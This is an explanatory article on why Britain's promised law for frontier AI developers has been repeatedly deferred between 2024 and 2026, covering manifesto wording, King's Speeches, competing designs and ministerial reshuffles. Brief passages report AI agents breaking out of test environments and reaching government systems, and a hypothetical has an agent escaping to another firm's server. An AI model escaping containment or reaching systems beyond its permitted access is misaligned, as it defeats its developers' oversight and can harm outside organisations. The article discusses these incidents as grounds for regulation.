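# The United Kingdom's repeatedly deferred frontier AI bill

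## What did Labour promise, and how does a promise become law in Britain?

The United Kingdom has no law that puts duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. The Labour Party promised one in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, which it won, but by December 2026 its ministers had introduced no bill. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most powerful models if it passed such a law, Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

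"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, whereas older AI tools mostly did a single job. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models. A model that led the field in 2024 is ordinary by late 2026, so a statute covering "the most powerful models" needs a definition that changes as models improve. No text of the promised law on frontier AI developers, the frontier bill for short, ever reached Parliament.

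### The manifesto pledge

The pledge is half of one sentence on page 35 of the manifesto. To make the development and use of AI models safe, the Labour Party (2024) proposed "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the other half, it proposed "banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes" (deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of real people).

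Banning sexual deepfakes is much simpler than setting binding rules for frontier developers. Making a sexual deepfake is an act by one person against another, so Parliament has to define the offence and set a penalty, and existing police and courts can then enforce the law. Regulating frontier developers also requires deciding which models the rules cover, what their makers must do, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that refuses. The manifesto gives no detail on any of this.

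The sentence appears under the heading "Driving innovation", in a chapter on economic growth, close to pledges to support the AI sector and clear planning barriers to new datacentres. It directly follows a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office that would help regulators speed up approvals. Labour therefore offered voters its AI rules as part of a plan for growth, and any minister who later thought the rules would hurt growth could cite the same page in objecting to them.

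The deepfake ban is a harm-specific law, meaning a statute or clause aimed at one identified harm. A stand-alone frontier law, which some writers call "unbundled" regulation, covers only the developers and risks of the most powerful models. On the natural reading of the pledge, the frontier bill would have been a law of this kind, though "binding regulation" could also have meant a chapter in a larger bill. A combined, or "bundled", AI law covers frontier risk along with other AI matters such as discrimination or copyright. The European Union's AI Act is the obvious example. It bans certain practices, sets rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

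Ministers have since carried out the deepfake half of the sentence through clauses in other bills. The frontier half is still outstanding.

### The policy Labour inherited

Labour's pledge broke with the policy that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set out in March 2023 in a white paper, a formal statement of what a government means to do, often ahead of legislation. In this case, ministers did not plan to legislate, at least at first. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), lists five principles for AI in every industry. A system should be safe, reliable and hard to attack. People should be able to learn how it works and why it produced a given result, as far as the setting requires. It should treat people fairly, and some person or organisation should be accountable for it. Anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome and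 get a remedy.

None of the five principles had legal force. Existing regulators were to apply them within their own fields, using their existing powers, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator. They argued that rigid new duties could hold back innovation and slow the state's response as the technology changed, and that the existing regulators knew their own sectors.

The approach is to regulate how AI is used rather than the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, wrote in the foreword that a chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. On that view, health regulators should oversee the medical advice, and the article summaries can be left alone. This is a reasonable position for most AI products. The danger of a credit-scoring tool, for example, depends on who uses it and for what, and a financial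 regulator is better placed to judge that than a new office of AI specialists.

In the white paper, ministers also said they expected to legislate, "when parliamentary time allows", to make regulators have "due regard" to the principles. They would drop the plan if monitoring showed that the system worked without it. The duty would have required nothing of companies that train models.

The approach works poorly for general-purpose models. Before a frontier model has any customers, a company trains it, tests it, perhaps uses it internally, decides on safeguards and releases it. During these steps, the model has no one particular use that would place it in a regulator's sector. A hospital may later buy access, and a health regulator can then examine how the hospital uses it. But if the model can also help a stranger break into a computer network, that ability belongs to no sector, and the developer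 made the important choices months earlier. Some British laws do apply to developers, such as data protection law when training material contains personal data, but no British regulator has a general power to make a developer test for dangerous abilities or to hold a model back.

In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described this gap in *Guardrails for growth*. The report's list of what British law lacks includes statutory powers to get access to models and powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee also said that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are hard to control once released. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a regulator who waits for a harmful use before acting will be too late.

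Under the Conservatives, leading developers made voluntary commitments that allowed the state's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) to test their new systems before public release. Before the election, the law firm Pinsent Masons compared this arrangement with Labour's plan for binding rules. AISI is not a regulator, and as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, news of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

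Sunak's ministers later said they were open to legislating, depending on how the industry behaved and on further consultation. A critic quoted by PoliticsHome argued that waiting would leave too little time, because a law takes a year or more to pass and ChatGPT had gone from niche research to mass use in about that time. If ministers start drafting only when companies stop cooperating, they face at least a year with neither cooperation nor a law. Starting early helps only if ministers know what to put in the law, which was far from certain in 2024.

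More than two years after Labour took office, the 2023 design is still government policy. According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), Reynolds defended it in December in much the same terms as his Conservative predecessors.

### The King's Speech of July 2024

A manifesto is not legally binding. To put duties on a private company, ministers need a new Act of Parliament or a power that an earlier Act gave them. A government with a large majority, as Labour had from July 2024, controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons and can expect to win its votes there. By convention, the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, does not vote down the principle of a bill that carries out a manifesto pledge. A frontier AI bill would therefore have had about as good a chance of passing as any bill, but the government first had to draft it and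 include it in its legislative programme.

Parliament works in sessions, which usually last about a year and sometimes much longer. Each session opens with the King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads. The speech outlines the government's policies and proposed laws for the session, according to the UK Parliament's *State Opening of Parliament 2024* (2024). A bill included in the speech has a claim on parliamentary time and on the lawyers who draft legislation.

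In Labour's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, ministers undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" that would "place requirements on those working to develop" the most powerful AI models. The target was the same as in the manifesto, but the commitment was much weaker. In the sentence just before the AI pledge in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which is about employment rights, the government "will legislate", and the name of a bill follows in square brackets. No bill is named after the AI sentence. "Seek to" is a promise to try, and "appropriate" left open whether the rules would get their own bill or form part of another.

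The AI sentence has neither a bill in brackets nor a plain commitment to legislate. The missing brackets alone would not prove much, since the pledge to restrict junk food advertising has none either, but that pledge does include the words "will also legislate".

The government's overall legislative programme was ambitious. *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a think tank, counts 40 bills, the most in any such speech since 2005. They included bills on arbitration law and the legal status of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, but none on AI.

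Reuters reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". The technology news site UKTN (2024) reported that people had expected an explicit commitment to a bill, though it counted the speech as the first concrete step towards AI legislation. The law firm Osborne Clarke suggested that either the law was not ready or ministers wanted another consultation because they could not settle the harder questions. The firm also noted that officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had already been working on draft AI legislation. DSIT led on AI policy until Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor as prime minister, abolished it in 2026.

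The wording of the speech removed a deadline for the bill but did not rule it out. Governments can introduce bills that were not in the speech, as the Institute for Government notes. The promise on deepfakes became law even though the speech did not mention it. Ministers could have introduced a frontier bill the next month. They could also have let the whole session pass without one and still truthfully said that they were seeking to establish the appropriate legislation.

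### Bills, amendments and committees

A government bill begins when a minister introduces it and Parliament publishes the text. Members debate its principle at second reading, then examine its clauses in committee. Both Houses must agree on the same wording before the King's assent makes it an Act. Ministers sometimes publish a draft first so that people can find faults early; the 2024 King's Speech included four such drafts. A bill still unfinished when the session ends is lost unless Parliament votes to carry it over into the next one, and a general election ends nearly all unfinished bills. After the 2024 election, Labour had to start again on Conservative bills about tobacco and football governance.

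Ministers have repeatedly postponed the frontier AI bill before introducing it to Parliament, so MPs cannot propose changes to it or vote on it, and companies cannot say which clause they object to. This makes the reasons for each delay hard to test. It also leaves the next government with much less text to reuse than if the bill had been introduced and lost.

MPs and peers who are not ministers can also introduce bills, known as private members' bills, but these get little debating time and rarely pass without the government's help. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel brought forward a private member's bill to ban the development of "superintelligent" AI. Figueiredo (2026) judged it unlikely to become law because the government did not think it was the "right approach". Figueiredo also reported that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures on national security.

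Ministers who want a narrow measure can add it to a bill already before Parliament. Any member may propose an amendment, but a government amendment has the majority behind it and normally passes, provided it fits the subject of the bill. A clause added late also skips the debates the rest of the bill has already been through. In October 2026 the government proposed such a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

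A clause like that can create a delegated power, which lets ministers make the detailed rules later, by regulations. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but can almost never amend them. The 2024 programme included an example, the Product Safety and Metrology Bill, whose purpose was to let ministers update product rules. Delegated powers suit AI in one respect, because a technical threshold fixed in an Act may be out of date before the Act takes effect. But MPs vote for a power without seeing the rules ministers will make with it, and a future minister may make none.

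Select committees are groups of MPs from several parties who examine a department's spending, administration and policy, take evidence and publish recommendations. They have no part in passing bills, and ministers are expected to reply to their recommendations but need not agree. Seven of the eleven members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are Labour MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, so its complaint that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI came largely from the government's own party.

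Byrne wrote to the government about AI regulation on 16 September 2026. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied a week later that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan did not mention a bill in the letter.

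## What would the law have required of AI developers?

The government has published no bill, so the only evidence of what the law would have required comes from ministers' remarks, press reports and proposals from outside government. These sources describe four designs. Two came from inside government, and there is little evidence for either. The other two, a select committee's report and a private member's bill, are public, but ministers have adopted neither.

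### The short bill of 2024

After the election, ministers planned a short bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to AISI for testing. It would also turn these companies' existing voluntary commitments into legal duties and make AISI, then part of DSIT, a legally independent body.

The requirement that companies keep their commitments is the easiest to trace. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that Peter Kyle, Labour's first science secretary, said the party would work to make those commitments mandatory. The testing duty is known from press accounts of the plan, and nobody has published a definition of the covered models or a penalty for refusing.

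AI companies made their main commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, proposes simply enforcing what companies have agreed to, including testing before deployment and openness with government about how they manage risks. He argues that this could reduce the overall burden of regulation, because regulating only the uses of AI is not always efficient. If a hundred firms build products on one model, it makes sense to check the model once rather than every product.

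These promises would be hard to turn into law because each company wrote its own thresholds. A court that enforced them would hold a cautious company to a stricter standard than a careless one, and any company could escape by rewriting its policy. To prevent that, Parliament would need a longer bill that either set minimum thresholds or gave somebody the job of approving each company's.

The testing duty would have mattered because AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The 2024 plan would have made it illegal for a company to refuse testing. But the known outline of the bill does not require companies to pass the tests, and it includes no power to stop a release. Legal independence would have made it harder for a minister to suppress an awkward result, but it would not have allowed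 AISI to stop a release.

### The testing plan of 2026

The second design is even less clear. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had worked on compulsory pre-release testing. Five days later, in the letter to Liam Byrne that ruled out no options, Narayan denied writing to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He instead referred Byrne to his own article in the Times.

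In October, with Andy Burnham now prime minister, the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's *英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测* (2026) relayed reports of a somewhat different plan, which would require frontier companies to submit safety reports to the government and accept monitoring. It also quoted Narayan as saying that companies building models that can carry out tasks on their own must do more to address the risks.

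A testing requirement would give the state its own evidence about a model, while a safety reporting requirement would give it the company's account. Monitoring could also continue long after release, whereas pre-release testing would have ended by then. Ministers may have changed the plan when the government changed, or the two reports about the bill may describe parts of the same plan. Without a published proposal, it is impossible to tell which, and neither report should be treated as evidence of a finished design.

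### The committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest public account of what a frontier law might contain. The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework and recommends action on each, but the report is not a draft bill.

The first gap is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. Most of the other gaps depend on this one. If a tester finds that a model can carry out half the steps of a cyberattack without help, somebody else still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

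The second gap is the lack of statutory powers to access models, which the 2024 bill would also have addressed. The third is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Byrne raised a recent case when he questioned Burnham on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). When a developer can edit what outsiders publish about it, readers cannot easily tell whether it removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

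The fourth gap concerns training, internal use and containment within the company. Containment means the measures that stop a model from acting outside the environment its developers set up. The committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A law that applied only at release would come too late for such incidents.

The fifth gap is the absence of a requirement for safety evidence before release. Such a requirement could shift the burden of proof to the company. When AISI tests a model and finds nothing alarming in the time it has, the company can go ahead. If the law required the company to show that the model was safe enough, an inconclusive test would count against release. This would be a much heavier duty than anything in the known outline of the 2024 bill, and the science may not support it yet, because nobody has a reliable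 way to prove that a general-purpose model lacks a dangerous ability.

The sixth gap is the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and the seventh is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Incident reporting is probably the least controversial item on the list, while the power to stop a model is far more contentious. In September 2026 the government rejected an emergency "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC.

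That argument has some force against a power to stop, but little against the first six items. The British government can learn from an incident report what to defend against, wherever the model is on sale.

The eighth gap is weak safeguards for irreversible release, which mainly means publishing a model's weights. The committee adds that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which will probably spread faster because they are cheap and easy to access. A British duty on developers would do little about a model posted online by a Chinese company with no British business.

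The ninth gap is liability and redress, meaning who pays when a model causes harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes how developers can pass liability for their systems on to deploying organisations, which often have less money and are less able to spot a fault or prevent the harm. Liability does not depend on a regulator foreseeing the accident, but it is much weaker against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

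The tenth gap is protection for whistleblowers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard in October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). British employment law already protects some workers who disclose lawbreaking or a danger to health and safety. But an engineer who thinks the company rushed a safety test may struggle to show either, particularly while the law requires no test. New duties on developers would therefore make whistleblowing easier, even without a clause specifically about it.

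The committee thinks one frontier statute would not be enough and proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic measures. British health and safety law places a similar general duty on employers. Such a duty has the advantage of covering dangers nobody listed in advance, but an AI developer could not easily know beforehand what would satisfy a regulator or a court.

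In his answer to Byrne, Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks and rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and a commitment to AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the labs. Byrne said the principles echoed the committee's report, which is fair for reporting and verification, but they do not mention liability or whistleblowers. Burnham presented the principles, which do not outline a British bill, as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) likewise describes a principle for nations to adopt together.

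### Why the committee wants a regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants somebody other than AISI to enforce the rules. AISI's work has so far depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to recruit good people, and the committee wants to protect both. A company may be willing to show an unfinished model to scientists who will help it find faults, but it has good reason to be more guarded if they can also fine it.

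The AI Security Institute (AISI) can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power station, but its expertise does not settle how much of that risk the public should bear. The committee says such decisions must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. AISI does not seem to want to make them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements and hopes instead to help develop practices that could later become formal standards.

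ControlAI instead proposes making AISI itself the regulator, with powers to set and enforce safety standards. This would keep scarce expertise in one place, whereas a second body would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists or rely on AISI's findings. If it relied on them, companies would soon learn that an AISI test could lead to a penalty, and separation would protect less of the present goodwill than the committee hopes. I think the better reason for separation is that it would still keep the scientific judgement apart from the decision to punish.

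The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* treats this partly as a matter of timing. It says Britain may eventually need a new frontier regulator, but that safety standards and the science of the risks are still immature. One option is to give ministers interim powers and leave the regulator to a later bill. Ministers could then act from the first day, though they also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

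### Lord Holmes's AI authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023, before Labour took office. Holmes (2026) explains in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that the bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between their powers and monitor risks across the whole system. The bill also contains six core principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability and inclusion. The first five are essentially those of the Conservatives' 2023 white paper.

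Holmes's bill is a different kind of law from the one Labour promised. It would cover AI across the economy, including recruitment tools that are not frontier AI. He also wants developers to obtain consent and pay for the material they use, where applicable, which brings copyright into the same bill. A frontier developer could comply with most of it without showing AISI a model.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Its examples include the profiling of prisoners, automated warnings about workers and face recognition in public places. These are serious harms, but older and smaller models can cause all of them. A coordinating authority suits such problems well because they fall between existing regulators, but it does much less about a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in its own laboratory.

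Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. This does not show whether people would prefer the broad authority he proposes or a small body for frontier AI. A cross-sector bill was still a proposal without government backing when he asked ministers about it in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

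### The designs side by side

| | Short bill, 2024 | Testing plan, 2026 | Commons committee | Holmes bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | The few developers of the most powerful models | Frontier developers | AI developers, with frontier models as the main concern | Organisations across the economy |
| **What triggers a duty** | Probably the approach of a release | Release; later reports also mention safety reports and monitoring | Training, internal use, release and incidents | Developing or using AI |
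| **Who enforces it** | Unclear; AISI tests | Unknown | A regulator separate from AISI | Mostly existing regulators, which the Authority coordinates |
| **Sanction** | None published | None published | Powers to restrict or halt deployment, plus liability | Mostly left to existing regulators |
| **Evidence** | Ministers' remarks and press reports | Press reports | Published report | Published bill |

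The empty spaces in the government's columns matter because the effect of a testing duty would depend on the penalty for breaking it. A small fine would be a minor cost for a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds, while a ban on sales would make the duty one of the strictest AI rules anywhere.

### One release under two designs

A hypothetical Californian company finishes training a model in March. It uses the model internally to write software, and in April an agent running on the model gets out of a test environment and reaches another firm's server. The company plans to sell access to the model in June and to publish the weights of a smaller version in September.

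Under the 2024 design, probably nothing happens in March or April, because the company has not yet released anything and the known outline has no duty to report incidents. In May the company gives AISI access, as the law now requires. AISI finds that the model can break into a well-defended network and tells the company. The company's safety policy, now binding, forbids deployment above a certain level of risk, but the company says its new safeguards bring the model below that level. AISI disagrees. Unless the bill lets somebody overrule the company, sales begin in June. If the definition covered the smaller model, AISI would also have to test it before September.

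Now suppose Parliament had closed all ten of the committee's gaps. Rules on internal use apply in March, so the company must show how it contains the model before its staff start relying on it. It reports the April escape, and an employee who thinks the report leaves something out can go to the regulator without fear of dismissal. In May the company must submit safety evidence, which independent experts check against a risk level the government has set. When they disagree with the company, the regulator can hold back the June release. The regulator applies a stricter test to the release of the smaller model's weights, because that release cannot be reversed. If the model still causes harm, the victims can seek compensation.

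In this example, the second version clearly protects the public better, but it also gives the company many more reasons to sell the model elsewhere first. It could easily delay a harmless model by months. How often such delays would happen depends on where the government sets the acceptable level of risk, which is the first gap on the committee's list and the one Parliament would find hardest to close.

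### What the drafters would have to settle

Lawyers would first need to define which models the law covered. The usual method is to count the calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model learns from) and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, and doubling the parameters would put it over.

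A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But it doesn't measure danger directly. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold misses small models that are just as capable as the large ones it covers. Ministers could update the threshold by regulations, or define models by what they can do. The second option is more accurate but somewhat circular, since somebody has to test a model to learn whether the testing duty applies. Parliament could also let a regulator name the companies, as it did for the largest digital firms in 2024. This would fit "the handful of companies" in Labour's manifesto, but it could miss a newcomer.

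Regulating companies abroad is partly a legal problem and partly one of bargaining power. Parliament can attach duties to the sale of a service in Britain wherever the seller is based, and a British court can reach the staff and assets of a company with a London office. The committee therefore slightly overstates the legal limits when it says that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. Britain's position is weaker when a company would rather leave the market than comply. Jonathan Reynolds, as Constantin reports, said such a law was "not something any one country could pass".

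The problem that has grown most since 2024 is developers' internal use of their models. A duty that starts at release would not cover dangers that arise before customers get a model. AISI now says that risks are emerging earlier, during development, and in the letter that Burnham read to MPs it said that companies are using AI to build their next models. The law could instead apply when training passes a set amount of computing, or when staff first use a model for real work. Either trigger would be awkward to apply, because developers save many versions of a model during training and constantly adjust the ones they use. Requiring a fresh check of every version would be unworkable, but a single check could miss the dangerous one.

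## When was the bill postponed, and what was said each time?

For the first seventeen months after the 2024 election, the main question about the frontier bill was when it would arrive. From December 2025, ministers talked more about whether Britain needed one. They explained some of the changes on the record, but others became public only through newspaper reports based on unnamed sources. Such sources may know a timetable well, but they often have their own reasons for explaining a delay in a particular way.

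| Date | What people expected | What happened | Reason given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | An AI bill in the King's Speech | Ministers promised only to "seek" legislation | None in the speech | Official |
| February 2025 | A published bill by Christmas 2024 | A slip to summer 2025 or later | Staying in step with the Trump administration | Unnamed Labour sources |
| June 2025 | A short bill during 2025 | A delay of at least a year | A larger bill would also cover copyright | Unnamed government sources |
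| December 2025 | A broad AI bill in the 2026 session | Liz Kendall expected none | Specific problems came first | Official |
| May and June 2026 | Some form of AI bill | Ministers offered a bill on testing new products | Regulators know their own sectors | Official |
| Mid-2026 | A law on compulsory testing | The work lapsed | Unknown | Press report |
| December 2026 | A decision, with all options open | Jonathan Reynolds rejected a new law | Britain could lose access to models | Official |

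### Kyle's promise of a law in 2025

The King's Speech of July 2024 contained no AI bill and no date for one. Ministers did not explain why the bill was missing, which left lawyers to guess. On 6 November 2024, Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference on AI that the government would legislate in the following year. He said the voluntary agreements he wanted to make binding were working.

Kyle was the responsible cabinet minister and spoke on the record, so his promise is the fairest one to measure the later delays against. But he could not keep it on his own, because a cabinet committee decides which bills get time in Parliament. A department whose bill is late or controversial can easily lose its place to one whose bill is ready.

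In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched a plan to expand the British AI industry and said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. This was compatible with the date Kyle had given, since AISI was already testing models and a bill could still have followed that year. But Starmer himself set only a condition, and nobody could say when the government would understand AI well enough to meet it.

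### The two delays of 2025

On 24 February 2025, the Guardian, citing three Labour sources, reported that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but that it would not now reach Parliament before the summer. The newspaper said ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. On the record, the government said it was still committed to legislating and was refining its proposals before a public consultation.

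The two accounts are consistent on timing, since a government still refining its proposals is not about to publish a bill, but they differ on the reason. The sources' explanation fits what ministers did in public that month. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Neither decision proves why the bill slipped. The Christmas deadline passed about seven weeks after Trump won the election and a month before he took office. Ministers may have held the bill back to see what he would do, or the department may not have finished it. Both explanations fit the missed deadline equally well.

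The next delay was longer. On 7 June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill, which would cover copyright as well as safety and would not be ready before the next King's Speech. Ministers were then in a long dispute with the House of Lords over AI companies' use of creative work, and the larger bill could be used to settle it.

Ministers had reportedly postponed the short bill in February. In June they replaced it with one that would be much harder to write, and any rules for frontier developers would now have to wait until ministers had also settled what AI companies owed to musicians, authors and newspapers.

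The parliamentary calendar made this delay worse. The session that began in July 2024 might have ended in the summer or autumn of 2025, but the government kept it going until the spring of 2026. Postponing the bill to "the next session" could therefore delay it by most of a year.

### Kendall and the "overarching" bill

In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and made Liz Kendall science secretary. Kanishka Narayan became AI minister in Kendall's department. Responsibility for the frontier bill moved to ministers who had not made the original promise, although they had stood on the same manifesto.

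On 3 December 2025 Kendall told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session, which would start in mid-2026. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that the government preferred more specific laws on emerging problems, such as laws to protect children online.

Some readers concluded that the bill had been abandoned. CIPR's *December AI policy update* (2026), a review published by a professional body for public relations, had a headline saying the government had scrapped the bill, but its text described Kendall only as "all but confirming" that there would be none. According to Hersey, Kendall had told MPs only what she expected in one session.

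The word "overarching" describes the comprehensive bill of June 2025 much better than the short bill Kyle had promised in 2024. Kendall's answer, read strictly, left room for a law aimed only at frontier developers. But ministers had already merged that proposal into the larger bill, so when Kendall dropped the larger bill, she also dropped the public plan for frontier developers.

The CIPR review, drawing on Politico's reporting, lists what ministers planned to do instead. They hoped to address AI harms through the Online Safety Act and were amending a crime bill to tackle AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, while AISI would continue its work. The first two measures concern harm to identifiable people, so only AISI's voluntary testing dealt with frontier developers.

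Kendall's answer raised doubt about whether the bill would come at all, not just when. Each delay reported in 2025 had come with a later date, first the summer and then the next session. Kendall now told MPs that a general AI bill did not belong in the next session's programme, citing the government's priorities. A bill delayed because ministers rank it below their other plans, rather than because it is unfinished, can wait indefinitely.

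### The King's Speech of May 2026

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, again included no frontier bill. When peers debated AI regulation on 4 June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in the business and science departments, instead pointed to the regulating for growth bill announced in the speech. Her reply appears on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

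Lloyd said the bill would create "sandboxing" powers across the economy. A sandbox lets a business try out a new product under controlled conditions before selling it widely. This may well help a company with a new medical device or delivery robot, but nothing in Lloyd's description would require frontier developers to submit models for testing or report accidents.

She also said that, in the government's general view, regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In January 2026 ministers had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. The government was therefore active on AI regulation during these months, but its work dealt with how existing regulators handle AI products, while the frontier pledge concerned the companies that build the models.

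Lord Harper, a Conservative who had served in the previous government, asked why ministers had dropped their original commitment to legislate. He said he had not heard them explain the change. Lloyd answered that AI has many applications, and that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. She added that existing laws, including the Online Safety Act and data protection rules, cover some uses of AI.

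This is a sensible case for sector regulators, but it does not explain why Labour changed its mind. The Conservatives had made the same case in their 2023 white paper, and Labour already knew the argument when it promised a frontier law a year later. Lloyd also said only that "most" AI systems belonged with sector regulators, which left room for the exception Labour had made in its manifesto for the most powerful models.

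In his question, Harper described the lost commitment as a promise of cross-sector legislation, which is closer to Lord Holmes's bill than to Labour's pledge to regulate a handful of companies. He favoured a short law requiring existing regulators to apply shared principles, rather than a single AI regulator. Lloyd could therefore answer him by defending sector regulators, without discussing frontier developers.

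### Starmer's last attempt

According to a September report in the Guardian, Starmer's ministers returned to the subject in private during 2026 and worked on compulsory testing. The work lapsed in his last months in office.

This episode is hard to reconcile with Lloyd's answer in June. The work may have stopped by then, or she may have been defending the agreed policy while colleagues discussed a different one. Junior ministers cannot announce a bill that the cabinet has not approved, so her silence is weak evidence against the report.

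The reason for the lapse is unclear, but the prime minister's impending departure may be enough to explain it. A departing prime minister usually has little power to settle arguments between departments, and a testing law would have needed the agreement of ministers responsible for growth, security and relations with Washington. If that is the explanation, the second attempt at a frontier law failed for a reason unrelated to its merits.

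### Burnham abolishes the department

Andy Burnham made his first cabinet appointments on 20 July 2026. Kendall left the government that day (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*), and Burnham sacked Kyle as business secretary. The two cabinet ministers who had been responsible for the frontier bill thus lost their posts in the same reshuffle.

Jonathan Reynolds replaced Kyle. He had been business secretary until September 2025 and returned with science added to his responsibilities, according to Jones (2026) in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. Louise Haigh became minister for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026).

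Johnstone (2026) reported in *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day* that Burnham began reorganising the government on his first full day in office. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) described the change as a merger of the business and science departments. However, the change mostly split up responsibility for AI policy.

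According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from 22 July, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and AISI. Online safety went to the culture department, which also regained "Digital" in its name. Science and innovation went to Reynolds's department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A new AI Taskforce would drive overall AI strategy from the centre of government.

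The Cabinet Office explained the break-up by arguing that technology and innovation are not separate sectors of the economy and belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government and that experts were divided about the changes.

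This affected who might write a frontier bill, but did not decide whether there would be one. In the fact sheet, officials reassigned AI strategy and AISI but did not say which department would lead on AI legislation. The Cabinet Office is the natural candidate, but Reynolds's department and Lisa Nandy's culture department could also reasonably claim a say. Reynolds's department has most to do with the companies, and Nandy's runs the policy behind the Online Safety Act, the closest thing Britain has to a law regulating large technology firms' conduct.

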